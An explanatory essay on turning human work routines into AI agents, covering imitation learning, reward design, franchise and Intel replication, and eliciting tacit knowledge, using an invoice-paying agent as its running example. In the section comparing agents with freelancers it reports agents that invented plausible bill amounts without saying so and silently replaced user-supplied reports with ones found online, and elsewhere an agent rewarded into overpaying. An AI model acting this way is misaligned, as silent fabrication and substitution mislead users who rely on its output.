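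Using the history creates another risk once the agent starts work. Unlike the clerk's past payments, the agent's own payments are not evidence that the buyers agreed. If the agent mistakenly pays a doubtful invoice and then treats that payment as a sign that the supplier is reliable, it becomes more confident with every error. Researchers call this causal delusion. The office can reduce it by recording in the history who made each decision and whether anyone confirmed it.

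### Causal confusion and compounding errors

Cloning can also fail when the record contains everything the expert used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that more information can make a clone worse. The standard example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a model trained on video that includes the light can learn to brake when the light is on. The model then predicts the recorded braking very well but performs poorly on the road, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) reports that covering the light improves the driving dramatically.

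An invoice system might assign a payment reference as soon as the clerk approves an invoice. A model trained on complete rows could learn to pay whenever there is a reference, and would match the clerk's decision on every recorded invoice. But a new invoice would not have a reference yet. The emails that buyers sent to confirm the clerk's calls have the same problem. A developer can avoid the obvious cases by training the model on exactly the information that was available when the clerk made each decision.

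In less obvious cases, somebody has to experiment. De Haan and colleagues train policies that rely on different possible causes, then find the right one by trying the policies out or asking the expert about chosen situations.

Compounding errors are an older problem, and they get worse the more steps a task has. Suppose a clone makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps while it stays in situations the expert got into. After a mistake it may be somewhere the expert never was, with no examples to follow. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. With an error rate of ε and *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps can reach about

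ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

For 20 steps that is 2.1 wrong steps, and for 80 steps it is 32. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.8. A careful clerk's recordings make this worse in one respect, because they rarely show how to recover from a mistake such as entering an invoice under the wrong supplier.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

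1. Train a first policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, at first with the expert taking many of the turns.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each situation that comes up, including those the policy got into by mistake.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat with fewer turns for the expert.

With this method the error grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier approaches.

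Language-model agents drift in the same way. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift in agents trained to fix software bugs by copying Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared the histories that the trained agents and Claude produced on the same problems. The difference shrank slightly over about the first ten turns, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising.

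They then let a copy start each task and switched to the expert model at a random turn, so the expert had to continue from whatever situation the copy had created. They trained only on the expert's part. For the larger of two models, training on 3,000 ordinary expert recordings raised the success rate on a standard set of bugs from 31.2 to 36.0 percent, while training on 961 of the corrected runs plus 2,000 ordinary recordings raised it to 40.0 percent.

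Li and colleagues tested a version closer to the original DAgger, in which the learner and a stronger model take turns at random and the stronger model supplies the right action at every step. A small model with 8 billion parameters fixed 7.7 percent of bugs before training, 23.4 percent after cloning and 29.8 percent after the DAgger-style training.

These are solid improvements, but they address drift rather than missing information. A bug-fixing agent can read the same code as its teacher, which is another model and can label thousands of steps. An accounts clerk can't label that many, and even if the clerk labels another thousand mismatches "pay" or "hold" after phoning the buyers, the agent still can't tell them apart because it doesn't have what the buyers said. Expert labels help with hidden information when the agent can discover it during the task, or when the expert can answer "phone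 the buyer" and the agent can make the call.

### A customer-support assistant that learned from chats

The best evidence that a model can pick up tacit knowledge from records comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered small-business owners' technical questions by chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant that suggested replies and linked to internal documents. The assistant was built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

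The developer trained the assistant on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and gave more weight to chats by top performers. This goes beyond plain cloning because the training used information about which conversations had gone well and whose were worth copying.

Workers got the assistant at different times, even within one team, mainly because only two people were available to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare each worker's change in performance with the change among workers who didn't have it yet. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent overall and by 36 percent among the least skilled fifth of workers. With the assistant, workers two months into the job did as well as workers without it who had been there for more than six months. The most skilled fifth solved no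 more problems per hour, and their resolution rate and customer ratings fell slightly.

Two further findings suggest that the assistant passed on some of the skill of good workers. After it was introduced, less skilled workers' wording became more like that of skilled workers. And during outages, workers who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The second finding is more persuasive, though outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

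The results for rare problems are also encouraging:

| Topics | Share of chats | Reduction in chat time |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll, taxes and account access | 50% | About 10% |
| Moderately rare topics | 15% | About 14% |
| Rarest topics | 10% | About 11% |

A problem that one worker meets once a year may come up every day across thousands of workers, so a model trained on their pooled chats can learn from more cases than any one worker sees. Among problems that were equally common overall, the assistant helped most with those a particular worker had seen least. The accounts office has only one clerk, so it can't pool records across workers.

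But these figures measure speed, since the study didn't have resolution data for individual chats. A worker can finish a rare case quickly and get it wrong. The assistant also made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic, so workers handled those cases themselves. In other cases they still decided what to send and could reject bad advice. On average they followed only 38 percent of the assistant's suggestions.

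A later experiment gives another reason to look beyond speed. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer-service workers an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats got shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but they were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the best fifth of workers, customers came back more often when the worker had the assistant. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once, since these workers used it less than others and were more sceptical of it.

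The success in support chats is consistent with the theory of imitation, because a chat contains far more of the grounds for a decision than an invoice log does. It includes the customer's description of the problem and the worker's questions. Top performers ask more questions before they suggest a solution, and a model trained on their chats can learn to do the same. In the accounts office, the clerk asks the buyers by phone. If they had always used chat, and somebody had linked each chat to its invoice, a model could probably have learned whom to ask and what to ask.

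The top performers wrote many of the best training examples, but over time they followed the assistant more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the model during the study, but they warn that later versions may have fewer original solutions to learn from.

### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning, the method that developers use in simulated workplaces, trains an agent on the results of its own actions. Li and colleagues show that it is closely related to cloning. Both methods raise log π_θ(*a* | *s*), the log-probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. Cloning uses the expert's actions in the expert's situations and weights them all equally. Reinforcement learning uses the agent's own actions in its own situations, and weights each one by how much better than average the result was. An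 agent trained this way doesn't have to copy the clerk and might find a better procedure.

The agent could, for instance, learn to phone the buyer, even though the log contains no calls. Suppose a call costs $5 of people's time and always settles the question. Calling about all 60 mismatches then costs $300 a month, compared with $800 for holding them all and $3,000 for paying them all. If the reward includes these costs and the agent can make calls, training will favour calling.

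With a different reward, the same method would teach the agent to overpay. Suppose the office gave the agent one point for each invoice it paid without a complaint from the supplier. Suppliers rarely complain about receiving too much, so an agent that paid everything would get about 1,000 points a month. The clerk would get at most 980, because the 20 invoices the clerk correctly holds would earn no points. Basing the reward on past outcomes in the log would be no better, because the buyers' agreement is a hidden confounder there too.

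People can try to teach a model the reward by choosing between pairs of results, but the model can also learn the wrong reason for their choices. *Causal Machine Learning* reports that this happened in experiments on three robot tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. For example, clerks comparing finished invoice files might consistently prefer those with the right decisions, while the model learns to prefer files with a long comment.

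Even a correct reward can miss bad habits. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs in which the repaired software passed its tests, but in some of them the agent reread the same files in long loops. These runs made up less than 4 percent of the larger model's training data, yet leaving them in lowered its success rate from 40.0 to 36.4 percent. An invoice agent could similarly reach the right decision after phoning the same buyer six times, and it would keep making repeated calls unless the reward took the number of calls into account.

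An agent that seldom succeeds also learns little from rewards. A common method, GRPO, has the agent attempt a task several times and compares the attempts, so if all of them fail, there is nothing to compare. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model only from 7.7 to 8.2 percent, far less than cloning did. This result understates what reinforcement learning can do, because the model was small and GRPO used only 293 practice tasks, while cloning used 2,338. But it supports cloning first, so that the agent succeeds some of the time, and then training on outcomes.

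The office shouldn't let an agent learn by overpaying real suppliers, so most of this training has to happen in a simulation. The simulation needs a record of which extra charges each buyer agreed to, and the scoring program needs the right answer for each invoice. The real buyers could supply both for a sample of past mismatches. A random sample may still miss rare exceptions. Double approvals came up three times in 12,000 invoices, so 1,000 practice invoices drawn at the natural rate would have only about a 22 percent chance of including one. A developer can make them more common in the simulation, but only if someone has told the developer they exist.

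## Deciding whether to copy exactly or adapt

A developer who builds an agent from a routine has to decide how much of the routine to keep. Suppose the accounts clerk approves payments all day but sends the money in one batch at five o'clock. Suppliers sometimes notice a mistake and send a corrected invoice the same afternoon, and the wait lets the clerk take the first one out of the batch. The clerk may never have thought of the wait as a check, and it could look pointless to the developer because software could pay each invoice as soon as somebody approves it.

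Because of causal ambiguity, nobody can list all such steps in advance, so dropping any step is risky. Yet a new setting may force changes, as when a second office has buyers in another time zone. Researchers call this tension the replication dilemma. According to D'Adderio, an exact copy lets people use the original for guidance and diagnosis. If the copy does worse, they can look for differences between the two, and every deliberate change adds one more to investigate. But allowing no changes delays improvements, ignores local conditions and may provoke resistance to the new routine.

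### Working examples and documents

Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, studied companies that grow by opening many similar outlets, as McDonald's does. They argued that a successful replicator first experiments until it has a business model that works, and only then stops changing it and copies it on a large scale. They objected to the common view that such companies merely exploit a simple formula.

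The copying relies on a template, a working example of the routine that a copier can observe and consult. A manual covers only the questions its writer foresaw, whereas people can return to a template with questions that arise after their copy fails, as the laser builders did.

In *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer*, Jensen and Szulanski (2007) followed Rank Xerox, the European arm of Xerox, for eight years through three successive efforts to spread practices across 15 countries. Some efforts used a template and some didn't, so they could compare how far the same national units adopted a practice with and without one. Jensen's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Replication of Organizational Routines*, reports that templates made transfers more effective. It traces the benefit to "reference" and "persuasion", which roughly means that people had something to check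 their copy against and proof that the practice worked. This is better evidence than a single success story, although nobody assigned the templates at random and other things at Xerox may have changed between efforts.

Documents can help too, depending on what people do with them. In *Putting strategy into action*, Friesl, Larty and Jacobs studied a franchise with 56 outlets whose headquarters supplied manuals, checklists, letter templates and a list of sales rules called the "Ten Commandments". They interviewed 20 outlet owners and asked them to show how they used this material. Some uses helped owners focus and coordinate their work, while others left the documents disconnected from what the outlet did. A company that gives an agent the manual should therefore first check whether anyone in the office works from it.

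In 122 transfers within companies, Jensen and Szulanski (2004), in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices in Cross-Border Knowledge Transfers*, found that the more the recipient adapted a practice, the harder the transfer was. Companies often assume that adapting a routine makes it easier to transfer, especially across borders. The number of transfers and many of the questions match Szulanski's earlier survey, so the 2004 paper is probably a second analysis of the same data.

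The wording of the questions may also have biased the result. Jensen and Szulanski measured adaptation with seven questions, including whether the recipient had made "unnecessary modifications" and whether it had gone against experts' advice. A unit that made foolish changes would score higher on these two than one that made sensible changes. Another was whether an unexpectedly different environment had forced changes, and such an environment would make a transfer difficult even if nobody altered the practice. The study is better evidence against careless adaptation than against adaptation in general. It also covers only changes made before or during the transfer, not those made by people who had already mastered the practice.

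### Copy Exactly at Intel

The chipmaker Intel took exact copying to an extreme. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), former Intel chairman Craig Barrett recalls that the company had about half a dozen plants running nominally the same technology with different equipment and recipes, and that moving a product from one plant to another was "next to impossible". Barrett, who then ran manufacturing, told 21 senior executives that all the plants would become identical, even if they all voted against it.

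Intel's plants came to share equipment and recipes, and even air conditioning, floor tiles and paint. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, the identical paint was meant to reduce manufacturing defects. Intel had reason to match such small details, because its engineers had found that air pressure and the temperature of rinse water affected their chips, and in one case the length of a cooling hose had ruined the results.

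Exact copying also made faults easier to trace. Intel compared each new production line with the original at four levels: the physical inputs, such as gas flows; the output of each step; test structures on the chip; and the finished product. If something didn't match, engineers had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting something else, because the adjustment might upset a third thing that nobody was measuring. In one transfer, they found a subtle flaw in the chips' metal lines. Because the two production lines differed so little, they only had to review the known exceptions and look for copying errors, and within a week they had traced the flaw to a typing mistake in a recipe.

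The policy let engineers depart from the original where an exact copy was physically impossible, for instance because Europe has a different mains voltage. Improvements also continued, but every site had to adopt them at about the same time. Intel still says on its website that it transfers each new process identically from a central development factory, and that the factories then work on improvements together.

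Barrett's account can't show how much of Intel's success came from the policy. Intel was also training its whole staff in statistical process control after studying Japanese factories, and Barrett credits this discipline for the recovery visible by 1990. Offices also differ from chip plants in what they can copy. Intel could buy the same pump for every plant, but the accounts office can't have the same buyers in every branch.

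### What happened to franchise outlets that deviated

Franchising offers more cases to compare, because many independent owners run outlets on the same business model. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) examines an American chain that sold photocopying, office supplies and business services. An earlier version of the study, presented in 2007 and reported in MIT Sloan Management Review, covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001, of which 111 closed during that time. The failed outlets lasted 3.4 years on average, and none lasted more than seven.

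Headquarters recommended 12 standard products and the share of sales each should bring in, from 36 percent for the first on the list to 2 percent for the last. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales departed from this mix and what share of its revenue came from products that weren't on the list. An outlet one standard deviation higher on either measure was about twice as likely to fail, after allowing for its size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors.

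Only about 4.4 percent of the outlets closed during the period, so even if the risk doubled, more than nine in ten would have survived.

Sales are also an indirect measure of whether an outlet follows the chain's routines. An outlet next to a university may sell more photocopies because students want them. The researchers answered that outlets with an unusual sales mix also tended to sell products from outside the list, which suggests that their owners had chosen to depart from the model. They thought a new product could do damage indirectly, for example by changing whom the outlet hired and how it trained them.

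Financial trouble could also lead owners to adapt. An owner who is losing money may start selling greeting cards in desperation, and the outlet then closes because of the losses, not the cards. Allowing for past growth removes part of this problem, since many outlets in trouble have slow sales. But the researchers had no data on costs, so an outlet with healthy sales and a rent it couldn't afford would have looked much like a profitable one, even though its owner would have known about the trouble long before it showed up in revenue.

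One result in Jensen's dissertation fits this suspicion. Moderate adaptation was associated with better performance, but any adaptation early or late in a unit's life was associated with worse performance. The early result makes sense if newcomers change things they don't yet understand. The late result may come from owners trying anything as the business declines.

Evidence on early deviation is more helpful, because a first-year decision to deviate can't be a response to later failure. BYU News' *When innovation hurts* describes Jensen's study of Mail Boxes Etc., which sold buyers the right to build a franchise network across a whole country. Each buyer received a 52-week plan with 335 steps. "The problem is nobody knows for sure which of those 335 steps are important," Jensen said. Across 23 countries, the average buyer followed about half the steps. Following another 33 steps was associated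 with about 20 more stores over eight years, and following the whole plan was associated with 163 more than average.

Those two figures don't lie on a straight line. Half the plan is about 167 steps, which at 20 stores per 33 steps would give only about 100 extra stores. The figure of 163 therefore depends on the shape of the curve Jensen fitted, and 23 countries is a small sample for fitting a curve. Good organization might also explain both why a buyer follows more steps and why it opens more stores.

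The Austrian buyer decided at once that Austria was too different from the United States and recruited more educated franchisees who could innovate. These franchisees expected higher returns, which the changes didn't produce, and fewer people wanted to join. The Canadian buyer also thought the American model was a poor fit but copied it exactly for four years before adapting it. The Canadian network became the second largest in the company. BYU News reports that after eight years the advantage of copying faded and serving the local market became more important.

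A cleaner test of whether deviation causes failure would use outlets that deviated from the routine for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning* identifies one such reason in ten years of data from a very large American chain. The chain's regional offices opened new outlets and checked on existing ones. When a region opened outlets faster, its existing outlets followed the required routines less closely, apparently because the regional staff were too busy to check. An earlier version, *Scaling Rapidly While Maintaining Adherence to Operational Routines* (2022), found that the effect was stronger at inexperienced outlets. It argues that newcomers underrate the routine and overestimate their ability to find something better.

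If outlets with distracted supervisors later closed more often, that would strengthen the case that deviation does harm. But the study explains adherence rather than survival, and rapid openings could hurt older outlets by taking their customers even if deviation did no harm. So the franchise research supports copying closely at the start much more strongly than it supports copying forever.

### Copying and improving at the same time

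Freezing a complex process during a transfer can delay improvements for months or years, and a company that makes fast-changing products can't always wait that long. D'Adderio followed an electronics company that was moving production of a computer server and needed an exact copy and improvements at the same time.

D'Adderio argues that organizations can cope with conflicting goals by attending to them one at a time, as an older theory holds they do, only if the demands arrive separately. Here they arrived together, so the staff kept two sets of patterns going, one for staying aligned with the original and one for improving it. They supported each set with different tools, documents and groups of people. At any moment one goal was in the foreground and the other in the background, and the balance shifted as the transfer went on.

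The accounts office could do something similar by giving its agent a fixed set of instructions to follow every day and keeping a separate list where the clerk and the buyers propose changes. They might review the list briefly each month while the agent is new, and spend more time on it once the agent's results are steady. The office could then follow the instructions today and still improve them later, and no single buyer could quietly talk the agent into an exception that applied to everyone.

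D'Adderio's study explains how people managed the conflict, but doesn't show that they did better than a company that copied strictly would have. The study covers only one company, and D'Adderio describes the balance as always under challenge and never complete.

The choice also depends on what the company wants from the routine. Oldroyd, Morris and Dotson (2019), in *Principles or templates?*, analysed 237 international consulting projects. Projects that drew on written principles tended to be more responsive to the customer, while those that drew on templates were more cost-effective. For the invoice agent, "pay only what the company agreed to pay" is a principle, and "phone the buyer named on the purchase order" comes from the template. If nobody answers the phone, an agent with only the instruction to call is stuck, but one that also has the principle can look for another way to find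 out what the buyer agreed to.

### Agents that follow the same steps differently

Unlike a franchise owner, an AI agent can follow the same steps as a person but carry out each one in a completely different way. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people on 16 tasks, such as analysing data, designing a logo and copying figures from bills into a spreadsheet. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired three freelancers for each task, 48 in all. They tested four agent set-ups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source program OpenHands with each of two language models.

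The researchers recorded the freelancers' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens, and turned the recordings into workflows in four stages:

1. They merged trivial actions, such as consecutive keypresses. This cut the average recording from 5,831 actions to 981.
2. Software compared each screenshot with the next, pixel by pixel, and started a new segment wherever the picture changed sharply, as when somebody switched from a browser to a code editor.
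3. A language model joined neighbouring segments that served the same goal, since merely zooming in on a page can change most of the pixels.
4. The model described the goal of each small step, then summarized groups of steps into larger ones until it reached the whole task.

A model then judged whether the actions in each step matched the step's description. It rated 92.8 percent of the freelancers' steps as matching, and a manual check of such judgements gave largely the same results. The method can therefore produce a readable account of what somebody did on a screen, but a description that matches the actions may still miss why the person took them.

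Wang and colleagues found that people's and agents' workflows shared 83.0 percent of their main steps, nearly always in the same order, but that they carried out those steps differently. The agents used programs 93.8 percent of the time, even for visual work such as slides and logos, where people used design software and looked at the result. In a comparison of smaller steps, the agents' work matched the person's 34.9 percent of the time where the person had also written a program, but only 7.1 percent where the person hadn't.

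The agents took 88.3 percent less time than people on tasks that both completed. However, their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower. In one task, an agent couldn't read the scanned bills, so it invented plausible amounts and put them in the spreadsheet without saying so. In another, an agent had trouble with company reports the user had supplied and silently replaced them with reports it found online.

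The invented bills also show a weakness in comparing workflows. The agent made up five entries, but the software described that step as writing a program to extract data from the receipts it had just viewed, which was what the user had asked for. A company that checks only whether an agent's steps match the clerk's could wrongly conclude that this agent had copied the clerk's work faithfully. Intel's rule of comparing the inputs and outputs of every step would have caught the made-up entries, because the numbers in the spreadsheet weren't on the bills.

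None of these agents had learned from the freelancers' recordings. They did the tasks in their own ways, so the study doesn't show whether an agent trained on recordings would keep people's ways of working or lose them. The closest evidence is a small demonstration in which an agent given a human workflow for the bills viewed them one by one, extracted the data and completed the task correctly. A human workflow didn't help an agent that kept failing to find its way through a set of folders, probably because that agent already knew the procedure but couldn't carry it out.

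The freelancers also worked alone on assigned tasks, with no buyers to phone and no history with suppliers, so the study covers individual skill more than organizational routines. Because the agents date from 2025, their success rates and trouble with scanned bills are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Their tendency to use programs may well last longer, since a program is faster and more accurate than a person at cleaning 10,000 rows of data.

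### Checks that disappear when code replaces looking

People who work on a screen see more than their current step requires. Wang and colleagues note that people who build something by hand on the screen can check it as they go, whereas people who use a program have to stop and inspect its output. The freelancers also reread their instructions during long tasks, which may have kept them from drifting into false assumptions.

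An accounts clerk who opens an invoice to read the total also sees the rest of the page and can notice problems there. Replacing the clerk with a program that extracts only the total removes these checks. Nobody wrote them down because nobody performs them as separate steps, and screen recordings don't capture them either.

| What the clerk does | What the clerk may notice | What the agent needs instead |
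|---|---|---|
| Opens the invoice to read the total | A new bank account, or a note that half the order will follow | A comparison with the supplier's stored bank details, and an instruction to read the notes |
| Scrolls through the supplier's old invoices to find an order number | The same charge two weeks ago | A search for similar recent charges |
| Types in the amount | An extra zero | A warning when an amount is far from the supplier's usual range |
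| Sends the day's payments at five o'clock | A corrected invoice that arrived after lunch | The same wait, then a search for replacements |

To find such checks, the developer can play a recording back to the clerk, pause at each screen and ask what on it would have made the clerk stop. The developer can also list everything on the screen that the agent's program doesn't read. Most of it will be harmless to ignore, like the supplier's logo, and the developer can ask the clerk about the rest one item at a time.

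The agent can use programs and still keep these checks. A program can add up the amounts while a model that can read images looks at the whole invoice. But the developer has to ask the model a broad enough question. If asked only for the total, the model may return the correct number and miss a fraudulent bank account on the invoice.

### When to start changing things

The evidence favours copying first, matching the original's results, and then changing one thing at a time. For an agent, that means:

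1. Choose an office where the routine works now, and keep it running as the template. Copy what its people do, even where the manual differs.
2. Keep every source they consult, every question they ask and every wait, including those with no obvious purpose. The agent can skip the mouse movements as long as it has a substitute for what people saw while making them.
3. Make only the changes that the new setting forces, keep the purpose of each step, and write every change down.
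4. Compare the agent's decisions, errors and costs with the template's. If they differ, look for the cause, starting with the list of changes. Don't add a new rule to make the totals match.
5. Once the results match, change one thing, and compare again before changing the next.

In the second office, the agent can't copy the phone call because the buyers are asleep. The smallest change is to send the buyer a written question and hold the invoice until the answer arrives. This keeps the purpose of the call, but the agent can no longer hear the buyer hesitate. If the second office starts overpaying, that loss is the first possible cause to check.

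An agent that copies first should still leave out known mistakes, such as the two duplicate payments that the clerk called slips. Copying first also means that the agent will do some useless things for a while. Where mistakes do little harm and show up within hours, the office can reasonably start changing things sooner. It needn't wait four years, as the Canadian franchise did, but it should base the decision on how many exceptions the agent has handled rather than how many days have passed. Even 5,000 correctly paid matching invoices show very little about how the agent would handle mismatches.

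Changing one thing at a time is slow, but changing several together makes it hard to tell which change caused a problem. If the office makes five changes at once and the results get worse, any one of them or any combination could be responsible, which makes 31 possibilities.

Suppose the office first wants to test whether it can stop calling buyers about mismatches under $25, which come up 12 times a month. If it stops calling, it can't learn which of these charges the buyers would have rejected. It should therefore keep calling during the trial and record what the agent would have done without the buyer's answer. If buyers reject one such charge in 20, the office needs 59 cases, or about five months, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one rejection.

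Dropping the calls would then look worthwhile, since it would save $60 a month at $5 a call, and wrong payments would cost at most about $15. But the trial can't show what suppliers will do once they learn that nobody asks about small overcharges. The calls may have been discouraging such overcharges, so the office should watch how many mismatches under $25 arrive after it stops calling.

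## Getting the missing knowledge from the people who have it

A developer has to find out about the phone calls and the five o'clock wait before copying them, and often the people who do the work are the only source. In the mid-1980s, Xerox learned how much its repair technicians knew when Julian Orr, an anthropologist at its research centre in Palo Alto, took their training course and then followed them on service calls.

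### The repair technicians at Xerox

According to *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992), Xerox's official position was that a technician needed only to be able to read and use hand tools, because the service manual gave instructions for everything else. The manual consisted largely of decision trees written by the engineers who had designed the photocopiers.

Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells a story that Orr heard a senior technician tell his colleagues. One copier had four dicorotrons, parts that managed the electric fields used to make the copy. A short circuit in one of them used to burn out a circuit board. Xerox introduced a board that survived, but the copier then crashed with error code E053, which had many possible causes. The manual's list of parts to replace for E053 didn't include the dicorotrons. If a technician kept running the copier through enough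 crashes, it occasionally displayed another code, F066, whose instructions pointed directly to the dicorotrons. The senior technician and a colleague had taken four hours to discover this.

Orr and Crowfoot argue that such stories work because they describe the situation along with the fact. The rule "For E053, check the dicorotrons" would have given listeners only the advice. From the story, they also learned that it applied to copiers with the new board, that F066 might not show up, and that two competent people had been fooled, so they knew why to believe the advice and when it might stop being true.

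Little of this reached the company's records. Xerox tracked the calls taken and closed, the time spent and the parts used, so its data on this repair would have shown a long visit and a new dicorotron. The technicians also hid what they knew. One never wrote notes in his manual, because an inspector might take them as a sign of nonstandard service, but he kept a private sheet of tips for difficult repairs. Anyone who collected his official documents to train an agent would have got the manual without those tips.

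### What the tips database kept

Xerox's researchers first tried to help the technicians with an expert system, a program that diagnoses faults from stored rules. Technicians who saw it in 1991 called it ingenious but said it covered only faults that everyone could already fix. In *Communal knowledge sharing* (2011), Whalen and Bobrow, who worked on the project, recall learning that technicians needed help with problems that had no standard solution. The program had the same weakness as a diagram of the invoice routine that covers only the 940 matching invoices.

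The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips written by technicians. Each tip gave a problem, its cause and the solution. A local expert helped the author refine it, and other technicians and engineers checked it before everyone could see it. Xerox's French branch offered to pay for tips, but the technicians in the pilot group preferred to be named as authors because they thought payment would encourage people to submit many poor tips.

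In a two-month French trial, 40 technicians with an early version of Eureka had about 10 percent lower parts costs and service times than 40 similar technicians without it. The project's developers chose the participants and reported these figures, so the true effect may be smaller. Eureka eventually reached all 25,000 of Xerox's technicians.

In *Reproducing Knowledge: Xerox and the Story of Knowledge Management*, Cox (2007) compared Orr's study with later accounts of the database and found that they left out much of what Orr described.

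| What the technicians shared | What happened to it in Eureka |
|---|---|
| Symptoms, causes and fixes | Kept, and available worldwide |
| The false leads on the way to a cause | Mostly lost, because a tip goes straight to the cause |
| The history of one copier in one office | Lost |
| How to handle a particular customer | Mostly lost |
| Working out a new fault by talking it over | Replaced by a formal review of finished tips |

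The lost knowledge of customers mattered because misuse caused about half of the problems. Technicians had a saying, "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer." Tips could still include advice about customers in general, so Cox goes slightly too far in calling them purely technical. Brand reprints a tip about paper jams that contradicts Xerox's own training on how to load a certain paper and has the technician teach the customer to check the paper for curl. It ends with its author's name and an invitation to get in touch, so a tip could also lead technicians to a person who knew more.

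Cox had no access to Xerox and worked only from published accounts. He suspects that the company preferred the database version of the story partly because it sold the software. But the technicians seem to have valued Eureka too. One told the developers that Eureka and two-way radios were the two best things Xerox had ever given them. The radios restored some of what the database left out, because technicians in different buildings could work through a fault together.

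*Information use of service technicians in difficult cases* (Yamauchi, Whalen and Bobrow, 2003) reports that technicians facing a hard problem sometimes followed the company's repair procedure, but more often "gleaned", piecing together information from colleagues, tips and other sources. A skill file that contains only steps supports the less common approach, so it makes sense to add past hard cases, each with its circumstances and the name of someone to ask.

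### Watching the work

A developer who has to collect such cases should start by watching, because people don't mention the things they do without thinking. Orr once saw a technician begin a repair by going through the customer's wastepaper for spoiled copies, which showed a different fault from the one the customer had reported. The technician could explain this when asked, but an interviewer who hadn't seen it would have had no reason to ask.

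In a later project in Denver, Orr spent three weeks with technicians from four work groups. He chose groups with different machines and territories, and included one like those he already knew for comparison. The accounts office could similarly have somebody watch the clerk and at least one buyer, in an ordinary week and again at the end of the month. The observer should write down what they look at, whom they contact and what they skip. Most questions should wait for a pause, because a clerk who has to explain every step will work differently.

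A week of watching would cover about 15 of the 60 monthly mismatches but have only about a 6 percent chance of including a double approval, which happens three times a year. To learn about rare cases, the office has to ask people what they remember.

### Interviews about past hard cases

The critical decision method is an interview technique for drawing out experts' tacit knowledge. Klein and MacGregor describe it in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (1988), a report for the US Army Research Institute that draws on work with commanders who fight fires in cities and in open country. They argue that expertise often shows only in unusual cases. Any doctor can diagnose most patients' problems, and a specialist's deeper understanding matters in the few that the textbook doesn't cover. An expert simply asked to describe the job will probably describe the textbook part.

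The method also rests on a theory of how experts decide. Under time pressure, experienced people mostly recognize a situation as a familiar type and take the first action that seems workable, without comparing it with others. If an interviewer asks why they chose one option over another, they may invent a comparison they never made, so it is better to ask what they noticed.

The method extends an older one, and AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique* describes the steps the two have in common, which are roughly the first three below. An interview usually goes like this:

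1. Choose a case that was difficult or unusual, and interview the person who made the main decision.
2. Have the person tell the whole story from beginning to end, without interruptions.
3. Build a timeline, with times and durations, and have the person correct it.
4. Mark the points where the person made a decision or came to see the situation differently.
5. Go through the story again and ask about each point: what the person saw or heard, what it reminded them of and what they expected to happen next.
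6. Change the facts and ask what they would have done, and ask where a beginner would have gone wrong.

Suppose the accounts clerk picks an invoice from March that was $900 too high. The timeline shows the clerk phoned the buyer at 10:10, looked through the supplier's old invoices, phoned the warehouse at 10:40 and then held the invoice. The interviewer marks the end of the first call as a decision point, because the buyer had said the charge was fine but the clerk kept looking.

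| Question | The clerk's answer |
|---|---|
| What did you notice on the call? | She said it was "probably fine" but couldn't say what it was for |
| What did that remind you of? | A supplier that billed us for a full order and delivered half |
| What did you expect to find? | A short delivery, so I rang the warehouse |
| What if the difference had been $40? | I'd have paid it |
| What would a new clerk have done? | Heard "fine" and paid |

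The clerk might never have stated the rule that a buyer's approval counts only if the buyer can say what the extra charge is for. An agent that had learned to phone the buyer about every mismatch would still have paid this invoice. The answer about $40 is less reliable than the others because the clerk is guessing about a case that never happened, so the interviewer should look for a similar case that did happen.

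Interviewing five or six experts is usually enough before new interviews stop adding much, according to *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response*. That study interviewed ten, each with at least ten years' experience. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases* also interviewed ten specialists, each about a recent case that was hard to diagnose or treat. The accounts office has only one clerk, so a project there would have to cover more cases per person and interview the buyers as well.

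Klein and MacGregor warn that choosing whom to interview is hard. Senior people may be too busy, the best performers may not like talking, and rank or years of service can be a poor guide to skill. Experts may also avoid contradicting one another in a group, which is a reason to interview them separately. Memory is another problem, because people know how the case ended and may remember noticing a clue they recognized only afterwards. The interviewer can check the timeline against the log and other people's accounts, but can't check what the clerk noticed on the phone.

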